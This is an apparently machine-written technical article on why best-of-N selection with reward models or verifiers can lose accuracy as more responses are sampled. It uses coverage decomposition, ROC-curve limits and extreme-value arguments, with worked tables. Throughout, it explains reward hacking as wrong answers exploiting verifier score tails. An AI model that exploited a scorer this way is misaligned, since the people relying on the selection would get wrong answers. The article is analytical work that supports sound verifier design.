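# Why reward-model selection can get worse as more responses are sampled

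## How best-of-N selection works and where its decline was first seen

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model writes N separate responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. The second model is usually a reward model, a network trained to give better responses higher scores. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the N responses differ, and the model may solve a problem on the tenth attempt that it failed on the first. Accuracy often rises with N at first and then levels off. In some experiments it then falls, so the system does worse with a very large number of responses than with a moderate number.

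Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes four programs in this order:

| Program | What it does | Correct? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Returns the middle element without sorting the list | No | 0.41 |
| 2 | Sorts the list and returns the middle element, or the average of the two middle ones if the length is even | Yes | 0.83 |
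| 3 | Returns the mean | No | 0.22 |
| 4 | Sorts the list and always returns a single middle element | No | 0.88 |

With N = 3 the system returns program 2, which is correct, but with N = 4 it returns program 4, which fails on most lists of even length. Program 2 is still among the candidates, but the reward model scored program 4 higher despite its small bug. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mistake in real reward models. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, they trained several to rank Python programs, and the models systematically ranked wrong programs too high when the bug was small and left the overall structure intact.

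The N responses form the *candidate pool*. A *verifier* judges the candidates and can be a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a set of tests. Program 4 is a *distractor*, an incorrect candidate that the verifier scores above the correct ones in its pool. *Top-score selection* returns the highest-scored candidate, using only the candidates' order and no minimum score. A pass/fail check, such as a programmer's test suite, instead accepts any candidate that passes, and its *false positive rate* is the share of incorrect candidates that it accepts.

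Best-of-N selection depends only on how the judge ranks the responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector gets 0.90. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74. Such a judge might still agree well with human ratings over a whole dataset by distinguishing prompts with good responses from prompts with bad ones.

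### Coverage and selection accuracy

A best-of-N system can fail because the pool contains no correct candidate, or because it contains one and the verifier prefers something else. Overall accuracy cannot tell these failures apart, as *GRACE* (2026), a paper on a system that answers questions about tables of data, points out. It helps to write accuracy as a product:

$$\text{end-to-end accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection accuracy}$$

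*End-to-end accuracy* is the probability that the chosen candidate is correct. *Coverage*, which many papers call pass@N, is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct. With a single sample, coverage equals *pass@1*, the probability that one response is correct. *Selection accuracy* is the probability that the chosen candidate is correct, given that the pool contains a correct one. End-to-end accuracy is exactly coverage times selection accuracy, because no selector can return a correct candidate from a pool that has none.

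In *GRACE* the selector picked a correct candidate in 86.3% of the cases where one was available. That sounds good, but the pools were small and friendly: on average 3.66 valid candidates, of which 2.32 were correct, so a blind pick would probably have succeeded more than half the time. Larger pools appear in the work of Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, who collected 80 responses to each of 186 competition mathematics problems from two open-weight models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. A language model then scored every response without seeing the reference answer. Dividing their end-to-end figures by their coverage gives the last column here:

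| Source of the responses | Coverage at N = 80 | End-to-end accuracy | Selection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.62% | 86.56% | 91.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.58% | 58.06% | 80.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.94% | 75.81% | 82.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.55% | 81.72% | 87.4% |

The medium and high settings have nearly the same coverage but end up six points apart, mostly because of selection. Selection accuracy also depends on more than the verifier's general ability to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. A common measure of that ability is the *AUC*, the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random incorrect one. The verifier's AUC was lower on the Qwen responses (0.744) than on the gpt-oss ones (0.876), but selection accuracy was highest on the Qwen pool, presumably because it held more correct responses.

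Selection accuracy starts at 100%. When N = 1, a pool that contains a correct candidate contains nothing else, so even a useless verifier cannot go wrong. From there an imperfect verifier can only do worse. Growing pools also bring harder problems into the count: a problem enters as soon as one response in 80 is right, and finding that one among 79 wrong ones is a much harder job than finding any of 60. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests language models as judges of research agents, shows a related effect. The judges were less accurate at picking out a verified reference from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one flawed alternative. (That test adds wrong candidates only. In ordinary sampling the correct ones multiply too.)

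So a fall in selection accuracy is normal, and the system can keep improving despite it. End-to-end accuracy falls only if selection accuracy shrinks by a larger factor than coverage grows. This less common decline is the one that needs explaining.

In another experiment by Hariri and colleagues, selecting from the same responses raised accuracy with one score and lowered it with another. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, answered 120 competition problems 80 times each. A single response was right 75.56% of the time, and coverage at 80 responses was 91.67%, so a selector needs a selection accuracy of 82.4% to match the accuracy of a single response. Choosing the response to which the model itself had assigned the highest total log probability gave an overall accuracy of 77.50%, a gain of about two points, even though selection accuracy fell from 100% with one response to 84.5% with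 80. Choosing by the highest *mean* log probability per token gave 65.83%, a loss of almost ten points, with a selection accuracy of 71.8%. Neither score comes from a reward model, so the experiment only illustrates the arithmetic. When the scorer is a reward model, and true quality falls while the selected score keeps rising, the effect is usually called *reward hacking*.

### The verifier curve of 2021

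The decline appears in an early paper on trained verifiers, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021). The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, and used it to compare ordinary fine-tuning with best-of-N selection. Cobbe et al. fine-tuned a GPT-3 model for two passes over the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, on these marks to predict the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the fine-tuned model generated multiple solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one with the highest predicted probability.

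With 100 solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of solutions for the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved up to about 400 per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the decline to "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", which eventually outweighs the benefits of search. They used 100 solutions for most of their work because that number captured most of the gain, and they got better results from larger pools by taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions.

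The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The experiment measured accuracy as the number of solutions varied, which shows that the chosen solutions became worse but not what was wrong with them. Two details of the setup suggest different causes. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem, so a solution that appears once in a thousand samples would usually have been missing from its training data for that problem. The training solutions were also marked by their final answers, so some with flawed reasoning counted as correct. The verifier may therefore have learned to give high scores to flawed reasoning, even in familiar kinds of solutions.

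Later authors have compared their results with this curve, sometimes loosely. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier for the same problems and found that the verifier's lead over majority voting narrowed slightly with more than 64 candidates. They call this similar to the decay in the earlier paper, but a lead can narrow even when neither method gets worse, whereas the 2021 curve went down.

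### How researchers measure these curves

One can measure accuracy at pool size k by drawing k responses, checking the top-scored one, and averaging over several repeats, but this takes a lot of computation and the averages are noisy. Hosseini and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. It draws one large pool of M responses per problem, scores them all, and computes the fraction of all size-k subsets whose top-scored response is correct. Orlanski and colleagues have since used it for programs, and Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used it for mathematics and science questions in *When To Solve, When To Verify*.

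No actual enumeration is necessary. Sort the pool by score, and let α<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the candidate at rank i is correct and 0 if it is not. The candidate at rank i wins in exactly those subsets that contain it and take their other k − 1 members from the M − i candidates below it. Hence

$$\text{best-of-}k = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{M-k+1} \binom{M-i}{k-1}\,\alpha_i$$

Hosseini and colleagues work through an example with M = 10 and k = 4, in which the candidates at ranks 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 are correct. Of the 210 possible subsets of four, the candidate at rank 1 ranks highest in 84, rank 3 in 35, rank 4 in 20 and rank 6 in 4. Rank 8 is never highest, because a subset needs three lower-ranked candidates and only two exist. A correct candidate is therefore selected in 143 of the 210 subsets, or 68%, compared with 50% for a single random draw. The formula assumes that no two scores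 are equal, but in this example the wrong candidate at rank 5 and the correct one at rank 6 have the same score. Swapping them would raise the estimate to 71%.

The method is weakest at the right-hand end of the curve, where k is close to M, because the top-ranked candidate has weight k/M. In the example that weight is 0.4, so if the top candidate had been wrong, the estimate for k = 4 would have been 28% instead of 68%. At k = M the weight is 1, and the estimate for each problem is the correctness of a single response, either zero or one. When best-of-64 is estimated from 128 samples, which is a common choice, the top candidate has half the weight, the second about a quarter and the third about an eighth. Averaging over the very many possible subsets adds little because they overlap so heavily. A pool of 128 contains only two separate groups of 64.

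Hosseini and colleagues describe the estimate as having no variance, which is true only for a fixed pool, where the formula gives the same number every time. A fresh pool would give a different number, and the difference grows as k approaches M. The estimate is right on average, and averaging over many problems reduces the noise, but a lot of noise remains on benchmarks of a hundred or so problems.

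The resulting curves can also look more reliable than they are. All the points on a curve come from the same pools, and the weight on each top-ranked candidate grows smoothly with k, so a few problems on which the top candidate happens to be wrong will produce a smooth decline that can easily look like a trend. Error bars do not always help, because they are often computed by resampling the problems while keeping the same pools. Hariri and colleagues, who compute their accuracy bands this way, note that the method leaves out the variation from drawing new candidates. A decline is more convincing if it appears again with new samples, or if the pool is several times larger than the k at which accuracy starts to fall.

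### The distractor account

The remark about solutions that fool the verifier is the start of a fuller explanation of why accuracy falls. That explanation consists of three claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false.

1. A larger pool contains more wrong answers with high scores.
2. As the pool grows, these wrong answers increasingly outscore the right ones.
3. They score high because they are unlike anything the reward model saw in training.

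High-scoring wrong answers become more numerous largely because more responses are sampled. If one response in a thousand is wrong and scores above some high level, a pool of ten has a 1% chance of containing one, and a pool of a thousand has a 63% chance. But high-scoring right answers become more numerous at the same rate, so this growth alone cannot lower accuracy.

Accuracy can fall as the pool grows only if wrong answers make up a larger share of the highest scores, the *upper tail* of the distribution, than of the scores a little lower down. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) derives an exact formula for top-score selection, which implies that accuracy never falls with pool size if a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. One can check this condition directly by grouping candidates by score and looking at how many are correct in the top groups. A high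 AUC does not rule the problem out, because it averages over all pairs of candidates, and only the few at the top of a large pool have any chance of being chosen.

Unfamiliarity is a claim about causes, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. An *out-of-distribution candidate* is a response unlike those the reward model was trained on. The idea is that scores for such candidates are unreliable, so some are far too high. But unreliable scores can also be too low. Orlanski and colleagues removed programs with syntax errors from their training data, which made such programs unfamiliar to the reward model in at least that respect. At test time, the reward model ranked these programs near the bottom, at about 97th out of 128 on average. In the main experiments, the test programs with small bugs that the reward model missed came from the same generator as the training programs. Accuracy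 can fall even without a reward model, as it did when a language model's own responses were scored by the mean log probability it assigned to them.

None of this rules out unfamiliarity as a cause elsewhere, especially among the rare responses that win in pools of many hundreds. Testing this requires changing how familiar the reward model is with such responses, for instance by adding them to its training data, and checking whether the fall in accuracy goes away. Showing that the winning wrong answers look unusual would not be enough, since any response that beats several hundred others is likely to be unusual in some way.

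## Theory of top-score selection: when more candidates help and when they hurt

A larger pool contains more wrong answers with high scores. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on how many correct answers the pool also gains. In the simplest case, it gains none.

### A fixed pool with one correct answer

Put one correct candidate in a pool with m wrong ones. Let Y be the correct candidate's score, and let G<sub>w</sub>(y) be the probability that a random wrong candidate scores below y. The correct candidate wins if every wrong one scores below Y. If the scores are independent, this happens with probability G<sub>w</sub>(Y)<sup>m</sup>, and averaging over the possible values of Y gives

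$$P(\text{correct pick}) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_w(Y)^m\right]$$

G<sub>w</sub>(Y) is a probability, so raising it to a higher power cannot make it larger. Accuracy in such a pool therefore never rises as m grows, however good the verifier is.

Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that correct candidates score one standard deviation higher on average. A correct candidate then outscores a single wrong one 76% of the time, which is the verifier's AUC. The chance that it outscores every wrong candidate falls to 34% when there are 9 of them, 8.2% when there are 99, and 1.7% when there are 999. The verifier is equally good in all these pools, and in the largest it still picks the correct candidate about 17 times as often as random choice would. The chance falls because the correct candidate must outscore every wrong one, and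 larger pools contain more of them.

The judges in *Time to REFLECT* chose from fixed pools of this kind. Almost any imperfect judge would do worse on such a test as flawed alternatives were added, so a decline there does not mean that best-of-N accuracy would decline.

### Why sampling is different

When a language model fills the pool by sampling, it adds correct answers as well as wrong ones. If pass@1 is p, a pool of N responses contains about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, write the accuracy on a single problem as an average over the number of correct answers, k:

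$$P_N = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k} A_N(k)$$

P<sub>N</sub> is end-to-end accuracy with N responses, and A<sub>N</sub>(k) is the probability that the top-scored response is correct when k of the N responses are correct. In the fixed pool k is always 1, but in a sampled pool it grows in proportion to N, so a pool ten times larger has ten times as many correct responses that could get a very high score.

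Suppose first that the verifier is useless, meaning that correct and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores. The top-scored response is then as likely to be correct as any other, so accuracy equals pass@1 for every N. With a pass@1 of 10%, a pool of 1,000 responses contains about 900 wrong answers, many with high scores, but best-of-N is still right 10% of the time.

The next table compares this case with two pools scored by the normal-score verifier from before:

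| Pool size | One correct answer, the rest wrong | Sampled, pass@1 of 10% | Sampled, useless verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 34% | 29% | 10% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 52% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 71% | 10% |

With the same verifier, accuracy falls towards zero in the fixed pool and rises towards 100% in the sampled one. Selection accuracy in the sampled pools falls and then rises. It is 100% at N = 1, about 45% at N = 10, and 71% at N = 1,000, where the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer.

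The rise to 100% depends on the shapes of the two score distributions. If the wrong answers' scores were more spread out than the correct ones', accuracy would eventually fall to zero instead.

### The exact formula and its limit

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula that covers all of these cases. Let H(y) be the probability that a random response, correct or not, scores below y. The first response in the pool is correct with probability p. If it is correct and scores Y, it wins when the other N − 1 responses all score lower, which happens with probability H(Y)<sup>N−1</sup>. The probability that the first response is both correct and the winner is therefore p times the average of H(Y)<sup>N−1</sup> over the scores of correct answers. The same is true of every other response in the pool, and only one can win, so the N probabilities add up:

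$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb{E}\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right]$$

The average shrinks as N grows, as it did in the fixed pool, but the factor N grows because more correct answers have a chance to win. For the useless verifier, the two effects cancel exactly because H(Y) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of its (N − 1)th power is therefore 1/N, and P<sub>N</sub> equals p.

There is a second way to write the formula, which makes it easier to see when accuracy rises and when it falls. Let η(y) be the share of correct answers among responses that score y, and let M<sub>N</sub> be the highest score in the pool. Then

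$$P_N = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(M_N)\right]$$

Adding a response to a pool can raise the highest score but never lower it. So if η never decreases as the score rises, accuracy never falls as N grows. This is why *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* can rule out a decline under the same condition.

As N grows without limit, M<sub>N</sub> approaches the top of the score range. If the share of correct answers among responses with a given score converges to a fixed value as the score approaches the top, accuracy converges to the same value. The lower scores, where nearly all responses lie, do not affect this limit.

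In the normal-score example with a pass@1 of 10%, the share of responses that are correct keeps rising with the score. It is 15% at 1 standard deviation above the average wrong answer's score, 58% at 3, and 91% at 5. Larger pools reach higher scores, so their top-scoring response is more likely to be correct.

The formula assumes that the responses are independent and that the verifier scores each one on its own. Both assumptions hold when the model generates each response separately from the same prompt and a reward model scores them one by one. Independence fails for search methods that build new responses on the best earlier ones, and separate scoring fails for judges that compare candidates.

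### A verifier that helps at first and then hurts

Many verifiers use only a few distinct scores, such as marks out of ten, so ties are common. Iyengar gives a version of the formula for this case. Sort the scores into bins from lowest to highest. Let r<sub>c</sub>[b] be the probability that a response is correct and falls in bin b, r<sub>w</sub>[b] the probability that it is wrong and falls in bin b, and R<sub>b</sub> the probability that it falls in bin b or lower. All N responses fall in bin b or lower with probability R<sub>b</sub><sup>N</sup>. Subtracting the probability that they all fall below bin b leaves the probability that b is the highest occupied bin. If the system breaks ties at random, the winner is then as likely to be correct as any other response in that bin:

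$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right)\frac{r_c[b]}{r_c[b]+r_w[b]}$$

Consider an invented verifier with three bins, on a problem where pass@1 is 30%:

| Score bin | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Share correct within the bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9% |
| Middle | 0.23 | 0.12 | 66% |
| Top | 0.02 | 0.08 | 20% |

By the usual measure this verifier is fairly good. It puts most wrong answers in the low bin and most correct ones in the middle, and its AUC is about 0.74 if ties count as half. But one response in ten lands in the top bin, and four out of five of those are wrong. The formula becomes

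$$P_N = 0.09 \times 0.55^N + 0.66 \times \left(0.90^N - 0.55^N\right) + 0.20 \times \left(1 - 0.90^N\right)$$

The next table gives the resulting accuracy. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy of a verifier with equal-spread normal scores and the same AUC, on a problem with the same pass@1.

| N | Coverage | Accuracy, three-bin verifier | Accuracy, normal-score verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
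| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 76% | 45% | 50% |
| 8 | 94% | 39% | 58% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 28% | 66% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 22% | 72% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 20% | 77% |
| Limit | 100% | 20% | 100% |

At first the three-bin verifier helps, because a small pool is likely to contain a middle-bin response and unlikely to contain a top-bin one. A pool of four responses contains a top-bin response 34% of the time, and a pool of 16 does 81% of the time. When it does, the chosen response is usually wrong. At N = 16, accuracy is already below that of a single response, although the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer. The average score of the chosen response keeps rising as N grows, so this is reward hacking in the sense used for best-of-N.

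The two verifiers give exactly the same accuracy at N = 2, about 39.9%. This is no coincidence. With two responses, selection only matters when one is correct and the other is wrong, and then the correct one wins with probability equal to the AUC. The gain from the second response is therefore

$$P_2 - P_1 = p(1-p)\left(2 \times \text{AUC} - 1\right)$$

From N = 3 onwards the verifiers can differ, and by N = 64 one is right 20% of the time and the other 77%. AUC therefore determines the first step of the curve but not the rest. Yano and colleagues likewise describe the first step as depending on how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one, and the limit as depending on the upper tails of the score distributions. A verifier with an AUC below 0.5 makes accuracy fall at first, but accuracy can recover later if the very highest scores go mostly to correct answers.

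The curve would be the same whether the wrong answers in the top bin were unfamiliar to the verifier or ordinary mistakes that it had learned to reward.

### The limit as a slope of the ROC curve

A verifier's errors are usually shown with an ROC curve. Suppose the verifier accepts every response that scores above some threshold. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of wrong answers accepted, F, on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers accepted, T, on the vertical axis. The strictest thresholds lie near the origin, and the area under the curve is the AUC.

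The fixed pool from the start of this discussion has a simple expression in these terms. The probability that one correct candidate beats m wrong ones is a weighted average of the curve's height:

$$P(\text{correct pick}) = \int_0^1 T(F)\; m\,(1-F)^{m-1}\, dF$$

When m = 1, every part of the curve counts equally and the result is the AUC. When m = 99, more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds that accept fewer than 5% of wrong answers. In *A generalization of ROC AUC for binary classifiers*, Scherlis (2021) proposed measures of this kind for comparing classifiers when some thresholds matter more than others. The idea came from work on a filter for descriptions of injuries, where missing an injury was much worse than discarding harmless text.

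Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, built on this idea to describe best-of-N with sampled pools. They showed that accuracy on a single problem depends only on pass@1 and the ROC curve:

$$P_N = 1 - (1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F))$$

This formula is equivalent to Iyengar's, though it is written differently. Here ψ is the probability that a random response scores below the threshold, which is the same as H. The term after the minus sign is the probability that a wrong answer wins, derived as before, and accuracy is the remaining probability.

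The slope of the ROC curve at a given threshold compares how common that score is among correct answers with how common it is among wrong ones. The slope at the origin, α, makes this comparison for the very highest scores. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the curve starts at the origin and is smooth near it, then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P_N = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + (1-p)}$$

If α = 1, the limit equals pass@1. Selecting from a very large pool is therefore more accurate than sampling a single response only if α is above 1. If some correct answers outscore every possible wrong answer, the curve starts above the origin, and accuracy approaches 100% as the pool grows.

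In the three-bin example, the top bin contains 6.7% of the correct answers and 11.4% of the wrong ones, so the curve starts with a slope of 0.58, which again gives a limit of 20% when p = 0.3. The slope rises to about 4.5 in the middle bin and falls to 0.23 in the low bin. The curve is therefore not *concave*, because the slope of a concave curve never increases from left to right.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave. This restates the earlier condition, because a concave curve means that higher scores never come with a lower share of correct answers. Any true decline on a single problem therefore requires a curve that is not concave, though such a curve doesn't guarantee a decline. A dip in the share of correct answers among low scores may not reduce accuracy, because low-scoring responses are rarely selected.

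Dorner and colleagues found that *rejection sampling*, which draws responses one at a time until one scores above a threshold, approaches the same limit as best-of-N as the threshold becomes stricter. When the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of responses, but it cannot exceed the limit, which can be raised only by changing the scores at the top.

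To check the formulas, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each of several GSM8K questions. Language models served as verifiers, rating each response from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the ratings were averaged into a score. The predicted accuracy closely matched the accuracy of simulated best-of-N. However, the same 1,000 responses supplied both the ROC curves and the simulations, so the match confirms the algebra but does not show that the curves could predict results on new responses.

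In the same experiments, verifiers that performed similarly on small pools of responses could differ on larger ones. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Over the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as verifiers with few responses, but a clear gap opened between them as the number of responses grew.

Dorner and colleagues proved that a verifier's accuracy on small pools cannot, by itself, determine its accuracy on larger ones. For any verifier whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, and any pool size, two other verifiers have almost exactly the same accuracy curve up to that size, but one's accuracy later approaches zero and the other's approaches 100%. For example, one response in 100,000 might be a wrong answer that outscores everything else. Such a response appears in about one in 1,000 pools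 of 100, so it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice. In pools of a million it is nearly always present, and accuracy is close to zero. Knowing that the ROC curve is concave would rule out a fall in accuracy, but would not show how high accuracy could go.

### One problem and the average over many

The formulas apply to one problem at a time, whereas most published curves are averages over a benchmark. Applying them to scores pooled from many problems is misleading, because part of a good pooled AUC can come from telling easy problems from hard ones. Iyengar measured this effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which software agents fix real issues in open-source projects, with a language model scoring the proposed fixes. The AUC was 0.79 for pooled scores and 0.75 within a single issue. An issue's average score was also correlated with how often the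 agent solved it (r = 0.59).

Iyengar then used the binned formula to predict best-of-N accuracy on these issues for N up to 16, using only a few attempts per issue. Adjusting for each issue's average score reduced the typical error from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points. A simple power-law curve fitted to the accuracy at small N did better, with an error of 1.6 points. The formula is exact, but it needs the upper tail of the scores as an input, and a few attempts per issue contain little information about the tail. When Iyengar replaced the observed tails with those of a normal distribution, the prediction went from 5 points too high to 7 points too low.

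Averaging across problems can also hide a decline. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's problems behave like the three-bin example and the rest like the normal-score one. Average accuracy then rises at every step in the table, from 30% with one response to 48% with 4, 57% with 16 and 63% with 64. But on the three-bin quarter, accuracy falls from 45% to 20% as N goes from 4 to 64.

If the split is half and half, average accuracy is 47% at N = 4, 49% at 8, 47% at 16 and 32, and 49% at 64. On a graph, best-of-N would appear to have stopped making any difference, though accuracy is changing a great deal on every problem. After this flat stretch, the average eventually rises to 60%, halfway between the two limits.

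A similar effect appears in real data when the verification changes instead of the pool size. Iyengar studied verifiers that accept or reject each answer, and compared a majority vote of nine calls to language-model judges with a single call. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the extra calls lowered the best accuracy attainable with very large pools on 61% of the problems. The average over all problems barely changed, from 0.717 to 0.718.

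A falling average is therefore much more informative than a flat or rising one. If the ROC curve were concave on every problem, accuracy would never fall on any of them, so the average wouldn't fall either. A decline too large to be noise means that on at least some problems, higher scores go with a lower share of correct answers. The average can stay flat or rise even when a large minority of problems, or even half of them, have the same fault. Finding the fault in that case requires a separate curve for each problem, with enough responses per problem to show how often the highest-scoring ones are correct.

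## Theory of extreme scores: why a few wrong answers can come to dominate

On a single problem, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano and colleagues build their theory on this fact. Sampling more responses adds both correct and wrong answers, and in a large pool the outcome depends mostly on how fast each group's highest score rises as the group grows.

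### How the highest score grows

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random draws. Among m draws, the largest should lie near the level that one draw in m exceeds. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of landing more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e<sup>−x²/2</sup>. Setting this equal to 1/m gives x = √(2 log m), with the natural logarithm, so

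$$\text{highest of } m \text{ scores} \approx \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$$

This formula slightly overestimates the average maximum. For 1,000 draws it gives 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, when the true figure is 3.2. But it correctly shows that μ is added only once, while σ is multiplied by a factor that keeps growing with the number of draws. A group with a low mean and a large spread can therefore overtake a group with a high mean and a small spread, if both groups are large enough.

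For other distributions, a classical theorem by Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko limits the possibilities. If the maximum settles into a fixed distribution after suitable shifting and rescaling, that distribution has one of three forms:

| Limiting form | Typical scores | What the maximum does as m grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel | Normal | Creeps upwards |
| Fréchet | Power-law tails, such as the Pareto distribution | Jumps, driven by single outliers |
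| Weibull | A finite upper limit, such as the beta distribution | Closes in on the limit |

These are large-sample results, but they become usable at fairly small sample sizes. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) simulated the maximum of normal draws 10,000 times and found that the Gumbel form fits closely from about 32 draws upwards. The paper also points out that in a mixture of normal distributions, the component with the larger variance dominates the upper tail, which is relevant here because a pool of correct and wrong answers is such a mixture.

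### Four patterns

As before, the AUC determines whether a second response raises or lowers accuracy, and the upper tails determine the limit. Combining the two gives the four patterns that Yano and colleagues describe:

| Pattern | AUC | Heavier upper tail | Limit of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady gain | Above 0.5 | Correct answers | 100% |
| Delayed gain (fall, then rise) | Below 0.5 | Correct answers | 100% |
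| Rise then fall | Above 0.5 | Wrong answers | 0% |
| Steady fall | Below 0.5 | Wrong answers | 0% |

The first step and the limit do not always determine what happens in between. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that the accuracy curve cannot have more turning points than the curve that gives the share of correct answers at each score. With normal scores, that share turns at most once, so the accuracy curve also turns at most once, and the two steady patterns do not reverse direction along the way.

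The table leaves out limits between 0% and 100%. Yano and colleagues expect these to be very rare, because with normal scores they occur only if correct and wrong answers have exactly the same distribution. This expectation depends heavily on the scores being normal. The limit is intermediate whenever the ROC curve starts at the origin with a finite, positive slope.

### Normal scores and the turnover point

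Suppose correct answers' scores have mean μ<sub>c</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub>, and wrong answers' scores have mean μ<sub>w</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>w</sub>. The AUC is above one half exactly when μ<sub>c</sub> > μ<sub>w</sub>. Wrong answers have the heavier upper tail whenever σ<sub>w</sub> > σ<sub>c</sub>, however far apart the means are. So when correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy rises and then falls as more responses are sampled.

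To estimate where the wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal:

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}$$

Solving for n gives the turnover point:

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The result is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means are 1 apart and the spreads are 1.0 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, n* is about 23. Lowering the wrong answers' spread to 1.3 raises n* to about 259.

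Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover, not as the exact best pool size, and the difference can be large. The next table applies the exact formula for top-score selection to these two cases, with a pass@1 of 30%:

| N | Wrong answers' spread 1.4 (n* ≈ 23) | Wrong answers' spread 1.3 (n* ≈ 259) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 47% |
| 8 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 46% | 51% |
| 64 | 39% | 49% |
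| 256 | 30% | 44% |
| 1,024 | 20% | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at about 9 responses in the first case and about 19 in the second, both far below n*. It then declines slowly. In the first case, it falls back to its single-response level at about 250 responses.

Accuracy peaks early because the share of correct answers rises and then falls as the score increases. With a spread of 1.4, the share is 27% at the wrong answers' average score, 50% two points above it, 28% four points above and 2% six points above. Accuracy begins to fall once the top score is usually above the range where the share is highest, even if correct answers are still often selected.

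The formula for n* also does not account for pass@1, because it assumes both groups have the same size, n. With a spread of 1.4 and a pass@1 of 50%, the two approximate maxima are equal in a pool of about 46 answers, 23 of each kind. With a pass@1 of 30%, the wrong answers' approximate maximum is higher at every pool size.

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues simulated normal scores with pass@1 between 5% and 50%. All four patterns appeared where the theory predicted them, and n* agreed well with the best pool size in the rise-then-fall case. That agreement must depend on the parameters chosen. With spreads of 1.0 and 1.5, n* is about 7 and the true peak is at 6, but the gaps in the table above are much larger. The simulations confirm the mathematics for normal scores but don't show whether real scores behave this way.

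### Why accuracy approaches 100% slowly

Even when the correct answers have the heavier tail, selection accuracy with an imperfect verifier improves much more slowly than coverage does. If pass@1 is p, the chance that a pool of N answers contains no correct one is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which shrinks exponentially. With a pass@1 of 10%, that chance drops from 35% at N = 10 to 0.003% at N = 100.

Yano and colleagues show that the chance of choosing a wrong answer typically shrinks only as a power of N. For normal scores with r = σ<sub>c</sub>/σ<sub>w</sub> above 1, the main factor is

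$$N^{-(r^2-1)}$$

If the correct answers' spread is 1.5 times as large as the wrong answers', the exponent is 1.25. A pool ten times larger then cuts the error by a factor of about 18, leaving aside some slowly changing terms, whereas the same increase cut the coverage failures above by a factor of about 13,000. (The Gumbel approximation gives a different exponent, 2(r − 1), or 1.0 in this example. It is less accurate because the maximum of normal draws approaches its limiting form so slowly.)

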